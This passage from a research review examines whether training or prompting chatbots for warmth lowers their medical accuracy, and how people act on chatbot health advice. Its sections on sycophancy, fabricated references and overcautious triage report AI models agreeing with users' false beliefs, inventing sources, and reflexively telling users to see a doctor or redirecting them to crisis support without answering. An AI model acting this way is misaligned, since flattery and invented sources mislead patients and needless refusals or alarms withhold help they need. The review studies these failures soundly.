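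In the most important check, the researchers retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations in itself reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

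The researchers also tried a method that needs no retraining: a warm system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. The prompt also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. The preprint's figures for two of the models show this inconsistency.

| Change in errors (percentage points) | Warm training | Cold training | Warm prompt |
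|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, question alone | +4.8 | −7.1 | −4.4 |
| Llama-70B, false belief | +4.5 | −5.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-32B, question alone | +9.7 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-32B, false belief | +13.2 | −0.1 | +9.3 |

With the warm prompt, Qwen-32B made more errors and Llama-70B made fewer, so a warm tone doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, at least when the tone comes from a prompt.

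University of Oxford summarized the cold-training result under the words "Warmth itself is the cause". Shi and colleagues dispute this claim.

### The same conversations without the warm rewriting

Shi and colleagues argue that the natural comparison for a warm model is one trained on the same ShareGPT conversations with the original replies. Most of these conversations have several turns, while the tests consist of single questions with one correct answer. This mismatch between training data and later use, called a distribution shift, may make a model worse at the tests, whatever the tone of the conversations it learns to imitate.

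To test this, they rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations in three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies. The second used the prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues to make every reply warm. The third matched the tone to the subject, for example direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and warm for emotional problems. They trained three models on each version: Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1.

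Two of the 11 tests were medical. One was the multiple-choice form of MedQA. The other was Medical-o1, in which models work through a medical problem in free text and GPT-4o checks the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone fitted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
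| Qwen, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama, Medical-o1 | 43 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
| Qwen, Medical-o1 | 49 | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| DeepSeek, Medical-o1 | 47 | 37 | 37 | 36 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 49.7 |

The warm models scored 7.0 points lower on average than the untrained ones, but the models trained on the original replies also scored 6.3 points lower. Warm rewriting therefore accounts for only about 0.7 points of the loss, which is too small to distinguish from chance with tests of 500 and 700 questions. Without the models trained on the original replies as a comparison, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of warmth.

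The other tests had similar results. DeepSeek's mathematics score fell by 27 points with the original replies and by 23 with the warm ones. On trivia, Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more with the warm replies than with the original ones, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher with the warm ones.

Other research suggests that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even when it isn't meant to make a model warmer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The model's accuracy on a held-out set of factual questions fell by 7.4 points from its peak.

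### Training that matches the task

If distribution shift causes the loss of accuracy, training on material closer to the tests should reduce it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from the training portions of ten datasets, including 1,000 medical questions from MedQA and Medical-o1. GPT-4o answered every question twice, once warmly and once in a tone suited to the subject. The second tone was professional for medical questions and firm for users with mistaken beliefs.

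| Model and test | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 59 | 59 | 55 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 66 | 68 | 64 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| Llama, Medical-o1 | 43 | 47 | 46 |
| Qwen, Medical-o1 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, Medical-o1 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Average | 55.3 | 54.8 | 53.7 |

Most of the loss in medical accuracy disappeared, but fitting the tone to the subject doesn't seem to be the reason. The models trained to be warm throughout did at least as well, and on MedQA they beat the models with the professional tone by 2 to 4 points in every case. The match between the training questions and the tests appears to have mattered more.

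This is good evidence that a model can learn to be warm and keep its medical accuracy. It is weaker evidence about whether warmth itself reduces accuracy, because Shi and colleagues didn't train a neutral version on these examples. All three models were also much smaller than GPT-4o and may have learned some medicine from its answers, which could hide any accuracy lost to the warm tone. A company can't easily copy the method, since its users' questions don't come from a known exam.

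### Where warmth still had a cost

Models that were warm throughout did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. One prompt demands a persuasive article claiming that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. After the task-matched training, honesty scores fell in all three of these models.

| Honesty score on MASK (%) | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to subject |
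|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The fitted tone was better for all three, so choosing when to be warm may protect honesty even if it does little for medical knowledge. On the ShareGPT conversations, however, the warm models scored higher for honesty than those trained on the original replies, so the effect of warmth evidently depends on what else is in the training data.

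The largest drop in medical accuracy in Shi and colleagues' paper came from system prompts. They gave Llama-8B and GPT-4o-mini several, ranging from a minimal prompt that asked for direct and accurate answers to the very warm one that Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

| Correct answers (%) | Minimal | Lightly friendly | "Closest friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, MedQA | 55.0 | 56.0 | 42.6 |
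| Llama-8B, Medical-o1 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | 75.6 | 76.2 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Medical-o1 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 63.3 |

Llama-8B's score on Medical-o1 fell by half with the warmest prompt, even though the model was not retrained. A lightly friendly prompt did not reduce accuracy, and neither did a prompt that told the model to be warm about emotional topics and direct about factual ones. That second prompt gave Llama-8B its best MedQA score, 61.8%.

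Warmth probably does not account for the whole fall. The warmest prompt was also long and detailed, and it raised Llama-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, a gain that a friendlier tone would not be expected to produce. Still, a small model with a very warm prompt is easy to set up, and the result should worry anyone who plans to use one for medical advice.

Shi and colleagues also tested a form of training that rewards a model for empathic replies instead of giving it examples to copy. In a single run with a 7B Qwen model, the medical scores hardly changed (MedQA rose from 61% to 63% and Medical-o1 fell from 36% to 35%), but the scores for factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points.

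Emotional messages can also lower the accuracy of a model that has not been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to the medical problems, the unmodified Llama-8B's score on Medical-o1 fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. Its score was 42% when the emotional sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after. After task-matched warm training, adding an emotional sentence lowered the score much less, from 53% to 49%.

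### Does warmth training cause sycophancy?

Shi and colleagues' results are weak evidence on whether warm models agree more with false medical beliefs. In their sycophancy test, the model gives opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research after the user has expressed a view. Before any training, Llama-8B already chose the user's opinion 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly raise that rate. Most of these questions also have no agreed answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models would abandon a correct answer.

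Other studies suggest that warmth and agreement are linked in many models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters with different personalities, and in nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Most models, though, were less sycophantic when playing a character than when behaving as they ordinarily do.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity directly. The adjustments for warmth and sycophancy overlapped, and reducing sycophancy also made the model less warm. The researchers tried to remove the overlap but only partly succeeded. The overlap may help explain why a model trained only to sound warm would also agree more, but it doesn't show that warmth and sycophancy are inseparable.

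### How far the reply answers the cold-training control

Ibrahim and colleagues found that cold training on the ShareGPT conversations did little harm, while Shi and colleagues found that training on the unaltered conversations did a lot. Despite the apparent contradiction, both could be right, because cold replies differ from unaltered ones.

Direct, concise replies may help a model do well on factual tests. Llama-70B's error rate fell 7 points after cold training. If training on the conversations reduced accuracy somewhat but the concise style more than made up for it, cold training would look harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

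Even so, the cold control shows that response style affected accuracy, and the reply doesn't overturn this. The warm and cold versions of Llama-70B were trained on the same conversations with the same settings, yet their accuracy differed by about 12 points when the question was asked on its own. For Qwen-32B, the difference was about 8 points. A mismatch between conversations and exam questions can't explain these differences, since it affected both versions. But we can't tell how much of the difference came from warmth reducing accuracy and how much from coldness improving it.

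Shi and colleagues made the neutral comparison, but with different models, training and tests. Their largest retrained model had 8 billion parameters, while the cold control used models with at least 32 billion. Smaller models may be easier to damage, as Llama-8B's lower MMLU score suggests. Shi and colleagues also used about five times as much conversation data, counting repeats, and twice the learning rate used for Ibrahim and colleagues' open models. Heavier training could increase the damage from the conversations, making the effect of warmth look small by comparison.

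The format of the medical test may matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer MedQA in their own words, which lets a warm model soften or avoid the answer. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice, which requires the model to pick an option. Their Medical-o1 results are a better comparison, and there the warm replies scored only 0 to 2 points lower than the originals.

The difference between free answers and multiple choice weakens another of Ibrahim and colleagues' checks, the steady MMLU scores. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on short factual answers. The models' scores on tests that required written answers fell by 35 points on average, but their MMLU scores changed by no more than 3 points. A steady MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning has left a model's written answers undamaged. Ibrahim and colleagues' steady mathematics scores are more reassuring,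 because the models had to write out their solutions.

The obvious next experiment is to train Ibrahim and colleagues' five models on the unaltered versions of the same 1,617 conversations and repeat the tests. Warmth would explain most of the added errors if these neutral models were as accurate as the originals, whereas the training data would explain most of them if the neutral models did as badly as the warm ones. Until someone does this, the 8.6-point rise in medical errors is best read as the effect of one way of making models warmer, and how much of it is due to warmth itself is unknown.

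### What this means for current commercial models

Neither study shows that the chatbots people now use for health advice are less accurate because they are warm. The newest commercial models in these experiments were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Companies may train for warmth and accuracy together and correct any loss of accuracy before release, but they publish little about their methods. Ibrahim and colleagues say such methods may avoid some of the problem, but they expect many developers of companion and counselling apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs.

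*EmoMed* provides some evidence that the effect of an empathic tone on accuracy in commercial models depends on the model, as it did with the warm prompts. Adding the chatbot's empathic layer maintained or improved medical accuracy for most of the models behind it, but slightly reduced it for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The medical tests are also weak evidence about how warm models handle ordinary health questions. Someone with a swollen calf needs to know whether to see a doctor today, not which diagnosis fits a list of laboratory results. Neither study measured how often warm models understate urgency, and an error rate doesn't show this because it counts a wrong drug mechanism and a missed emergency as one error each.

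### How more errors and more acceptance could combine

If warmth makes a model less accurate and its readers less critical, the two effects multiply. As an illustration, suppose a neutral model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and readers accept 40% of those, or 8 wrong answers, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose warmth training then adds 8.6 percentage points to the error rate, as it did on Ibrahim and colleagues' medical test, and the warm tone raises acceptance of wrong answers to 57%. Readers now accept 28.6 × 0.57, or about 16 wrong answers, twice as many.

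| Source of the increase | Calculation | Extra wrong answers accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes more errors, and readers accept them at the old rate | 8.6 × 0.40 | 3.4 |
| Readers accept more of the errors the model already made | 20 × 0.17 | 3.4 |
| Readers also accept more of the new errors | 8.6 × 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 8.3 |

The loss of accuracy also reduces the benefit of the warm tone. In the worked example, where accuracy stayed at 80%, the tone did net harm only if a wrong answer did more than 3.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good. With the extra errors, only 71.4 answers are correct, and readers accept 75% of them. Readers therefore accept 5.6 more correct answers than before and 8.3 more wrong ones, so the break-even ratio falls to about 0.7. The warm model would then do net harm even if a wrong answer did somewhat less harm than a correct one did good.

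The dispute between the two studies therefore matters in practice. If warmth itself adds only 0.7 points to the error rate, as the average of Shi and colleagues' ShareGPT results suggests, readers would accept about 12 wrong answers instead of 16, and the break-even ratio would be about 3. A developer who could avoid the rest of the loss of accuracy with better training data would have a much stronger case for a warm chatbot.

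Nobody has measured these inputs together. The 8.6 points come from exam questions, the 20% error rate is an assumption, and the acceptance rates are invented. Experiments on readers have had conflicting results on whether a warm tone raises acceptance. Researchers could replace these guesses by giving readers answers from an original model and its warm version, and recording which ones they follow.

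The calculation also assumes that readers accept new errors as readily as old ones, which may be too optimistic when the new errors are sycophantic. If someone writes "I'm sure it's just a strain" and a warm model wrongly agrees, they have little reason to question the answer because they already believed it.

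## What happens when people act on chatbot health advice

The harm from overtrust depends on how often the advice is wrong, how serious the mistakes are and whether people follow it. In recent audits, the share of bad answers ranges from none to about half, partly because the researchers asked very different questions.

### How often chatbots give bad answers

The one-in-two figure comes from an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. By that standard, 30% of the 250 answers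 were somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic.

This error rate doesn't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" invites a list of recommendations, while "Does 5G cause cancer?" has a short answer that most chatbots can give. The models were also old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. Still, they answered confidently and refused only two of the 250 questions, so their wording gave readers little warning that an answer might be wrong.

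Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on diagnosis.

| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4.5 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash, 3.0 Pro |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 |
| xAI | Grok 3, Grok 4 |

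Each model worked through 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and received more information as each case went on. It had to list the possible diagnoses, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant facts. But when listing possible diagnoses earlier in the case, the models often failed more than 80% of the questions.

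The 80% figure overstates the problem, because a model that listed five of six reasonable possibilities failed the question. The researchers also turned off web search and optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered the scores, but the cases are public and the models may have seen them in training, which would have raised them. The weakness still matters because patients usually consult a chatbot when several diagnoses are possible. A strained muscle may be the most likely cause of a swollen calf after a flight, but a safe adviser keeps considering a blood clot until someone has ruled it out.

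Audits of newer models have mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, researchers asked four chatbots 11 questions each about a wrist injury. They found inaccurate or misleading statements in four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and judged no answer potentially harmful. However, a chatbot that makes no mistakes in 11 answers could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, an audit of 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets, found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested. It focuses on whether chatbots detect when an ordinary question about food becomes a question of clinical safety, as it can for someone at risk of a deficiency.

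Chatbots also still invent sources. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that, depending on the question, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study deferred much more often to answers with apparent support, so a fabricated reference may do more harm than no reference at all.

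The same paper describes an audit by Draelos and colleagues that came closer to ordinary use by testing chatbots on questions from patients seeking advice. Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) were unsafe. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), gives examples from an evaluation of the same four companies' chatbots. The chatbots recommended water for infants, left out emergency precautions about miscarriage, and suggested that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history.

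### Too little urgency and too much

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how well OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, advises patients on how soon to get help. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each with 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. The tool understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on how researchers pose the cases, so the rate among ordinary users could differ substantially.

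Chatbots can also be too cautious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognized all 28 psychiatric emergencies but assigned the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of the 112 cases, and it tended to overstate the urgency when it was wrong. Researchers at TU Berlin found that ChatGPT was similarly overcautious. In their view, as reported in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, a system that nearly always recommends seeing a doctor has little effect on decisions and may cause unnecessary visits.

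### The Oxford trial

Audits show what chatbots write, but not what people do with it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that measured people's decisions. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the demographics of UK adults and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026).

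The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Everyone then said what condition might explain the symptoms in their scenario and where the person described should seek help. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table uses figures from the trial's 2025 preprint, as Blackburn (2025) reported them in *Bot-ched advice*.

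| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, who had a search engine. They were also less likely to identify the condition, even though the chatbot could name a relevant condition 95% of the time.

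Even with all the facts, the models recommended the right level of care little more than half the time, so a user who gave a perfect description and followed the advice exactly would still often have gone to the wrong place. The models could identify the condition when given all the facts, but the correct answer got lost somewhere in their conversations with users.

### Where the conversations failed

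About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. One person described severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out how often they came and exactly where they were. The model suggested indigestion, although the full scenario pointed to gallstones. People without medical training can't know which details matter, and Bean argues that the chatbot should ask.

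Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other left out both details, and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine or tension headache and that they rest in a dark room. The missing details only partly explain the model's mistake, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis even when it comes on slowly.

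In this pair, the dangerous reply opened with "I'm sorry to hear that" and the correct one had no kind words. One pair of replies is not enough to show that the sympathy made any difference, and the trial did not vary tone.

In other conversations, the chatbot often mentioned the right diagnosis, but the user didn't include it in their final answer. A GP who worked on the trial explains in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that people did not always notice or remember it. Bean and colleagues add that replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart.

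Overtrust was therefore only one of the problems in the trial. The person who accepted a diagnosis of indigestion overrelied on wrong advice, but the advice was wrong partly because they had left out details. The person who read the right diagnosis and forgot it had the same outcome as someone who underrelies on advice, though they may never have decided to reject it. People who couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad had low sensitivity (d'), which neither more nor less trust would fix. If users had given the models every detail and believed the answers, they would have identified far more of the conditions.

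One limit of the trial is that participants were reading about someone else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or less coherently. The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which should help when users leave out details, but less so when they overlook the right answer.

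### Shorter symptom reports for chatbots

People may also leave things out because they are writing to a machine. The psychologist Moritz Reis, who led the 2024 study of author labels, tested this with colleagues in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026. They asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a physician would read the reports. They then used a language-model scoring method, validated by physicians, to rate how useful each report would be for judging urgency.

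The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) found that reports written for the chatbot were less useful, even when the writers had the symptoms at the time. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for the comparison reports. The difference of about five words may not matter, but it could include a detail like "it came on suddenly", which distinguished the two headache conversations in the Oxford trial.

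The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case. They also mention doubts about AI's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. If the first explanation is right, people might share more details with a chatbot that shows it has taken in what they've already said. But the experiment didn't test any of these explanations. It also provides no direct evidence about tone, because people wrote their reports without receiving a reply.

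### Four weeks of patients' diaries

In *More than Decision Support*, 25 patients in China kept diaries for four weeks of their use of chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek for conditions ranging from migraine to breast cancer. Of the 587 entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 29 only a clinician and 80 both.

The patients acted on the advice. A woman with an ear problem consulted two chatbots, which both called it serious, and she went straight to hospital for an examination. Another woman's doctor had recommended a course of light and ozone therapy. Her chatbot told her more than seven days could cause damage, so she decided to stop after one round, and her doctor later agreed this was a reasonable option. A third patient's doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day, but she put it off so that she could discuss it with the chatbot and her family. A fourth decided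 a symptom was harmless because her chatbot had said harmless changes last only a day or two.

The last case most resembles the swollen calf case, and we don't know whether the chatbot was right. The researchers deliberately made no corrections and did not have clinicians check the answers, so the diaries can't show how much of this reliance was overreliance.

The patients valued the comfort that chatbots gave them. All 25 mentioned emotional support, and it appeared in more than half of the daily entries. One patient feared that people would judge her for needing a gynaecological examination, but went after a chatbot encouraged her. Another dreaded seeing a doctor frown and found the chatbot gentler. Kindness may have made medical care easier for these two to face, a benefit that trust ratings would not measure.

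The researchers worry about the opposite case, "misplaced calm", in which a gentle and thorough explanation could reassure someone about a symptom that needs urgent attention. They do not report a case of it. They also observed that patients who knew less about AI were less alert to errors and often more satisfied.

The study had a small sample, mostly young women who already used AI a lot, in a health system where consultations may last only a few minutes. The researchers also paid $1.50 for each entry that recorded a chatbot consultation and nothing for days without one, which gave patients a reason to consult one more often.

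### What clinicians' empathy does for patients

The case for a warm tone rests mainly on research on human clinicians. Three reviews give a fair idea of how large the benefit is.

Jeremy Howick and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, *Effects of Empathic and Positive Communication in Healthcare Consultations*, covered 28 randomized trials with about 6,000 patients. Some trials tested empathy, and others tested positive messages, such as telling patients that a treatment would help. John Kelley and colleagues' 2014 paper, *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, pooled 13 randomized trials that tried to improve the relationship and then measured patients' health. Kelly Haskard Zolnierek and Robin DiMatteo's 2009 review, *Physician Communication and Patient Adherence to Treatment*, looked at whether patients followed their treatment.

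| Review | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Howick and colleagues, empathy | Pain, anxiety and satisfaction | 0.18 standard deviations better |
| Howick and colleagues, positive messages | Psychological outcomes, mostly pain | 0.43 standard deviations better |
| Kelley and colleagues | Health outcomes | 0.11 standard deviations better |
| Haskard Zolnierek and DiMatteo, training in communication | Adherence | Odds 1.62 times as high |

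An effect of 0.18 standard deviations means that a patient of an empathic clinician has about a 55% chance of doing better than a patient of an ordinary one, by the conversion Howcroft and colleagues used. That is a small effect, but empathic care is inexpensive and has few side effects. The effect on adherence looks larger. If half of patients would otherwise follow their treatment, multiplying the odds by 1.62 would raise that share to about 62%. In the correlational studies that Haskard Zolnierek and DiMatteo reviewed, patients whose physicians communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not following treatment, but those patients may have differed in other ways.

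Empathy could also help with diagnosis if patients tell a kind listener more, but the evidence for this with chatbots is thin. One patient in the diary study felt able to be "completely unreserved" with a chatbot because it wouldn't dismiss her questions, and another asked it about gynaecological problems to avoid being judged. In a 2014 experiment, *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues reported that people who believed software was running an on-screen interviewer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than people who believed a human was controlling it.

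This seems to contradict Reis's result, but the topics differ. Few people are embarrassed by a headache, so a machine's inability to judge offers no advantage there, but it may matter a great deal for a sexually transmitted infection. In both cases, the effect comes from talking to a machine, not from its warmth. To test warmth, researchers would have to have a warm chatbot and a neutral one ask people the same questions, then count the relevant symptoms reported to each. Fuller disclosure also carries a risk, because patients may assume that a chatbot that sounds like a friend will keep what they say private.

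For a chatbot, asking good questions may matter more than asking them kindly. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, patients who talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist rated the ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for patients who had no chatbot. They also rated the physician as more attentive (3.87 against 3.36). The patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 American adults, compared two structured chatbots with a minimally prompted one. People more often felt prepared for their appointment after using the structured versions, and clinicians rated the medical safety of all three as similarly high. In both studies, a physician saw the patient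 afterwards and could catch mistakes.

### What may not carry over to software

The adherence result is the hardest to apply to chatbots, because adherence just means following the advice given. It is a benefit when a physician has examined the patient and prescribed something suitable. If a warm tone makes people equally likely to follow a chatbot that has mistaken a blood clot for a strain, the same effect is overreliance. Anyone applying reviews of clinicians' communication to chatbots has to account for this problem, even though it can mostly be ignored when reviewing clinicians.

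Positive messages had the largest effect in Howick and colleagues' review, and less pain and anxiety is good for a patient whose condition is known. But when someone is still deciding whether to seek help, comfort may reduce the worry that could have led them to go to the hospital.

Besides speaking kindly, empathic clinicians may spend longer with the patient, notice a wince, or ask the question that changes the diagnosis. A trial that trains clinicians in empathy changes several of these behaviors at once, but a chatbot can copy the kind words without doing any of the rest. It also doesn't have to see the patient again next week, and some people won't believe that it cares. In Seitz's experiments, saying "I am sorry to hear that" made a chatbot, but not a physician, seem less authentic.

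An empathetic chatbot can still give unsafe advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, notes that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. It cites only one study for this, which isn't enough to conclude that empathetic answers are usually worse.

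Some benefits of chatbots have little to do with tone. Studies covered in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* found that patients took their medicines more reliably with chatbots that sent reminders and personalized messages. One study used pharmacy records to confirm the improvement for statins. A plain reminder might produce much of this improvement.

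### When people ignore correct advice

A cold tone could also do harm. Suppose the chatbot assesses the swollen calf correctly and writes: "Possible deep vein thrombosis. Attend an emergency department today." A frightened person might go at once. Another might find the message brusque, decide that the chatbot hasn't understood how mild the swelling is, and wait until morning. If they have a clot, this underreliance is as dangerous as believing that it's a strain.

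There is little direct evidence that a colder tone makes people reject correct health advice. Warmth had no statistically significant effect on agreement with correct answers in *The Decision to Verify*, and the health workers in Rajasthan accepted correct advice about equally often from the friendly chatbot and the neutral one. The best reason to expect some effect is the research on clinicians, which is more about relationships than wording.

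Frequent false alarms may be a bigger cause of underreliance than a cold tone. One patient in the diary study complained that she wanted advice on caring for herself at home, but the chatbot "kept telling me to see a doctor right away". Someone who has been told this about every cough may reasonably start to ignore it, however kindly it is phrased, and then ignore it about the calf as well.

Whether a warm tone would save or endanger people in an emergency depends heavily on which chatbot they use. The invented acceptance rates from the worked example can illustrate this for 100 people with an emergency. In that example, the warm tone raised acceptance of correct advice from 60% to 75% and of wrong advice from 40% to 57%.

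| | Understates 52 of 100 emergencies, like ChatGPT Health in its triage test | Recognizes all 100 emergencies, like GPT-5 in the psychiatric test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who accept correct advice to get help | 7.2 | 15 |
| Extra people who accept wrong advice to wait | 8.8 | 0 |

The warm tone does slightly more harm than good with the first chatbot. With the second, it leads 15 more people to seek help and misleads nobody. The second chatbot recognized all 28 emergencies, but 28 is too few to prove that a chatbot never misses one. Because it is cautious, it can also tell people without an emergency to get help they don't need, and the warm tone would make them more likely to accept that advice.

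## Ways to keep a warm tone without inviting overtrust

A good remedy for overtrust lowers acceptance of wrong advice without lowering acceptance of correct advice. Making people warier of everything a chatbot writes doesn't meet this standard, because they would then rely on it too little. Researchers have tested several remedies on medical questions, but mostly with neutral chatbots, so it is uncertain how well they would work with a warm one.

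### Saying "I'm not sure"

The main test of expressed uncertainty is an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Most also saw answers from "AI system A". The researchers had taken these eight answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four were wrong. Everyone could search the internet.

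One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and in a third, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Own final answer correct | Sensitivity (d') |
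|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 1.24 |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% | 0.96 |
| No AI | – | – | 74.2% | – |

The acceptance rates come from the paper's accuracy figures, since rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means choosing the right one. The d' values are rough estimates based on those rates.

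First-person hedges come close to meeting the standard. They cut acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points without reducing acceptance of correct ones. They also raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the separate analysis of correct and wrong answers was exploratory. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, and those on overall agreement and accuracy weren't statistically significant.

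Hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones even though they were placed at random, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own search when an answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't. This group also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than the group that saw no hedges (56% against 67%), so an occasional "I'm not sure" may have made people more careful in general. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they searched overall, so this explanation is tentative.

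Hedging also lowered acceptance of correct answers. In the impersonal group, acceptance fell by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 points for correct ones. In the first-person group, it fell by about 8 and 3 points, respectively.

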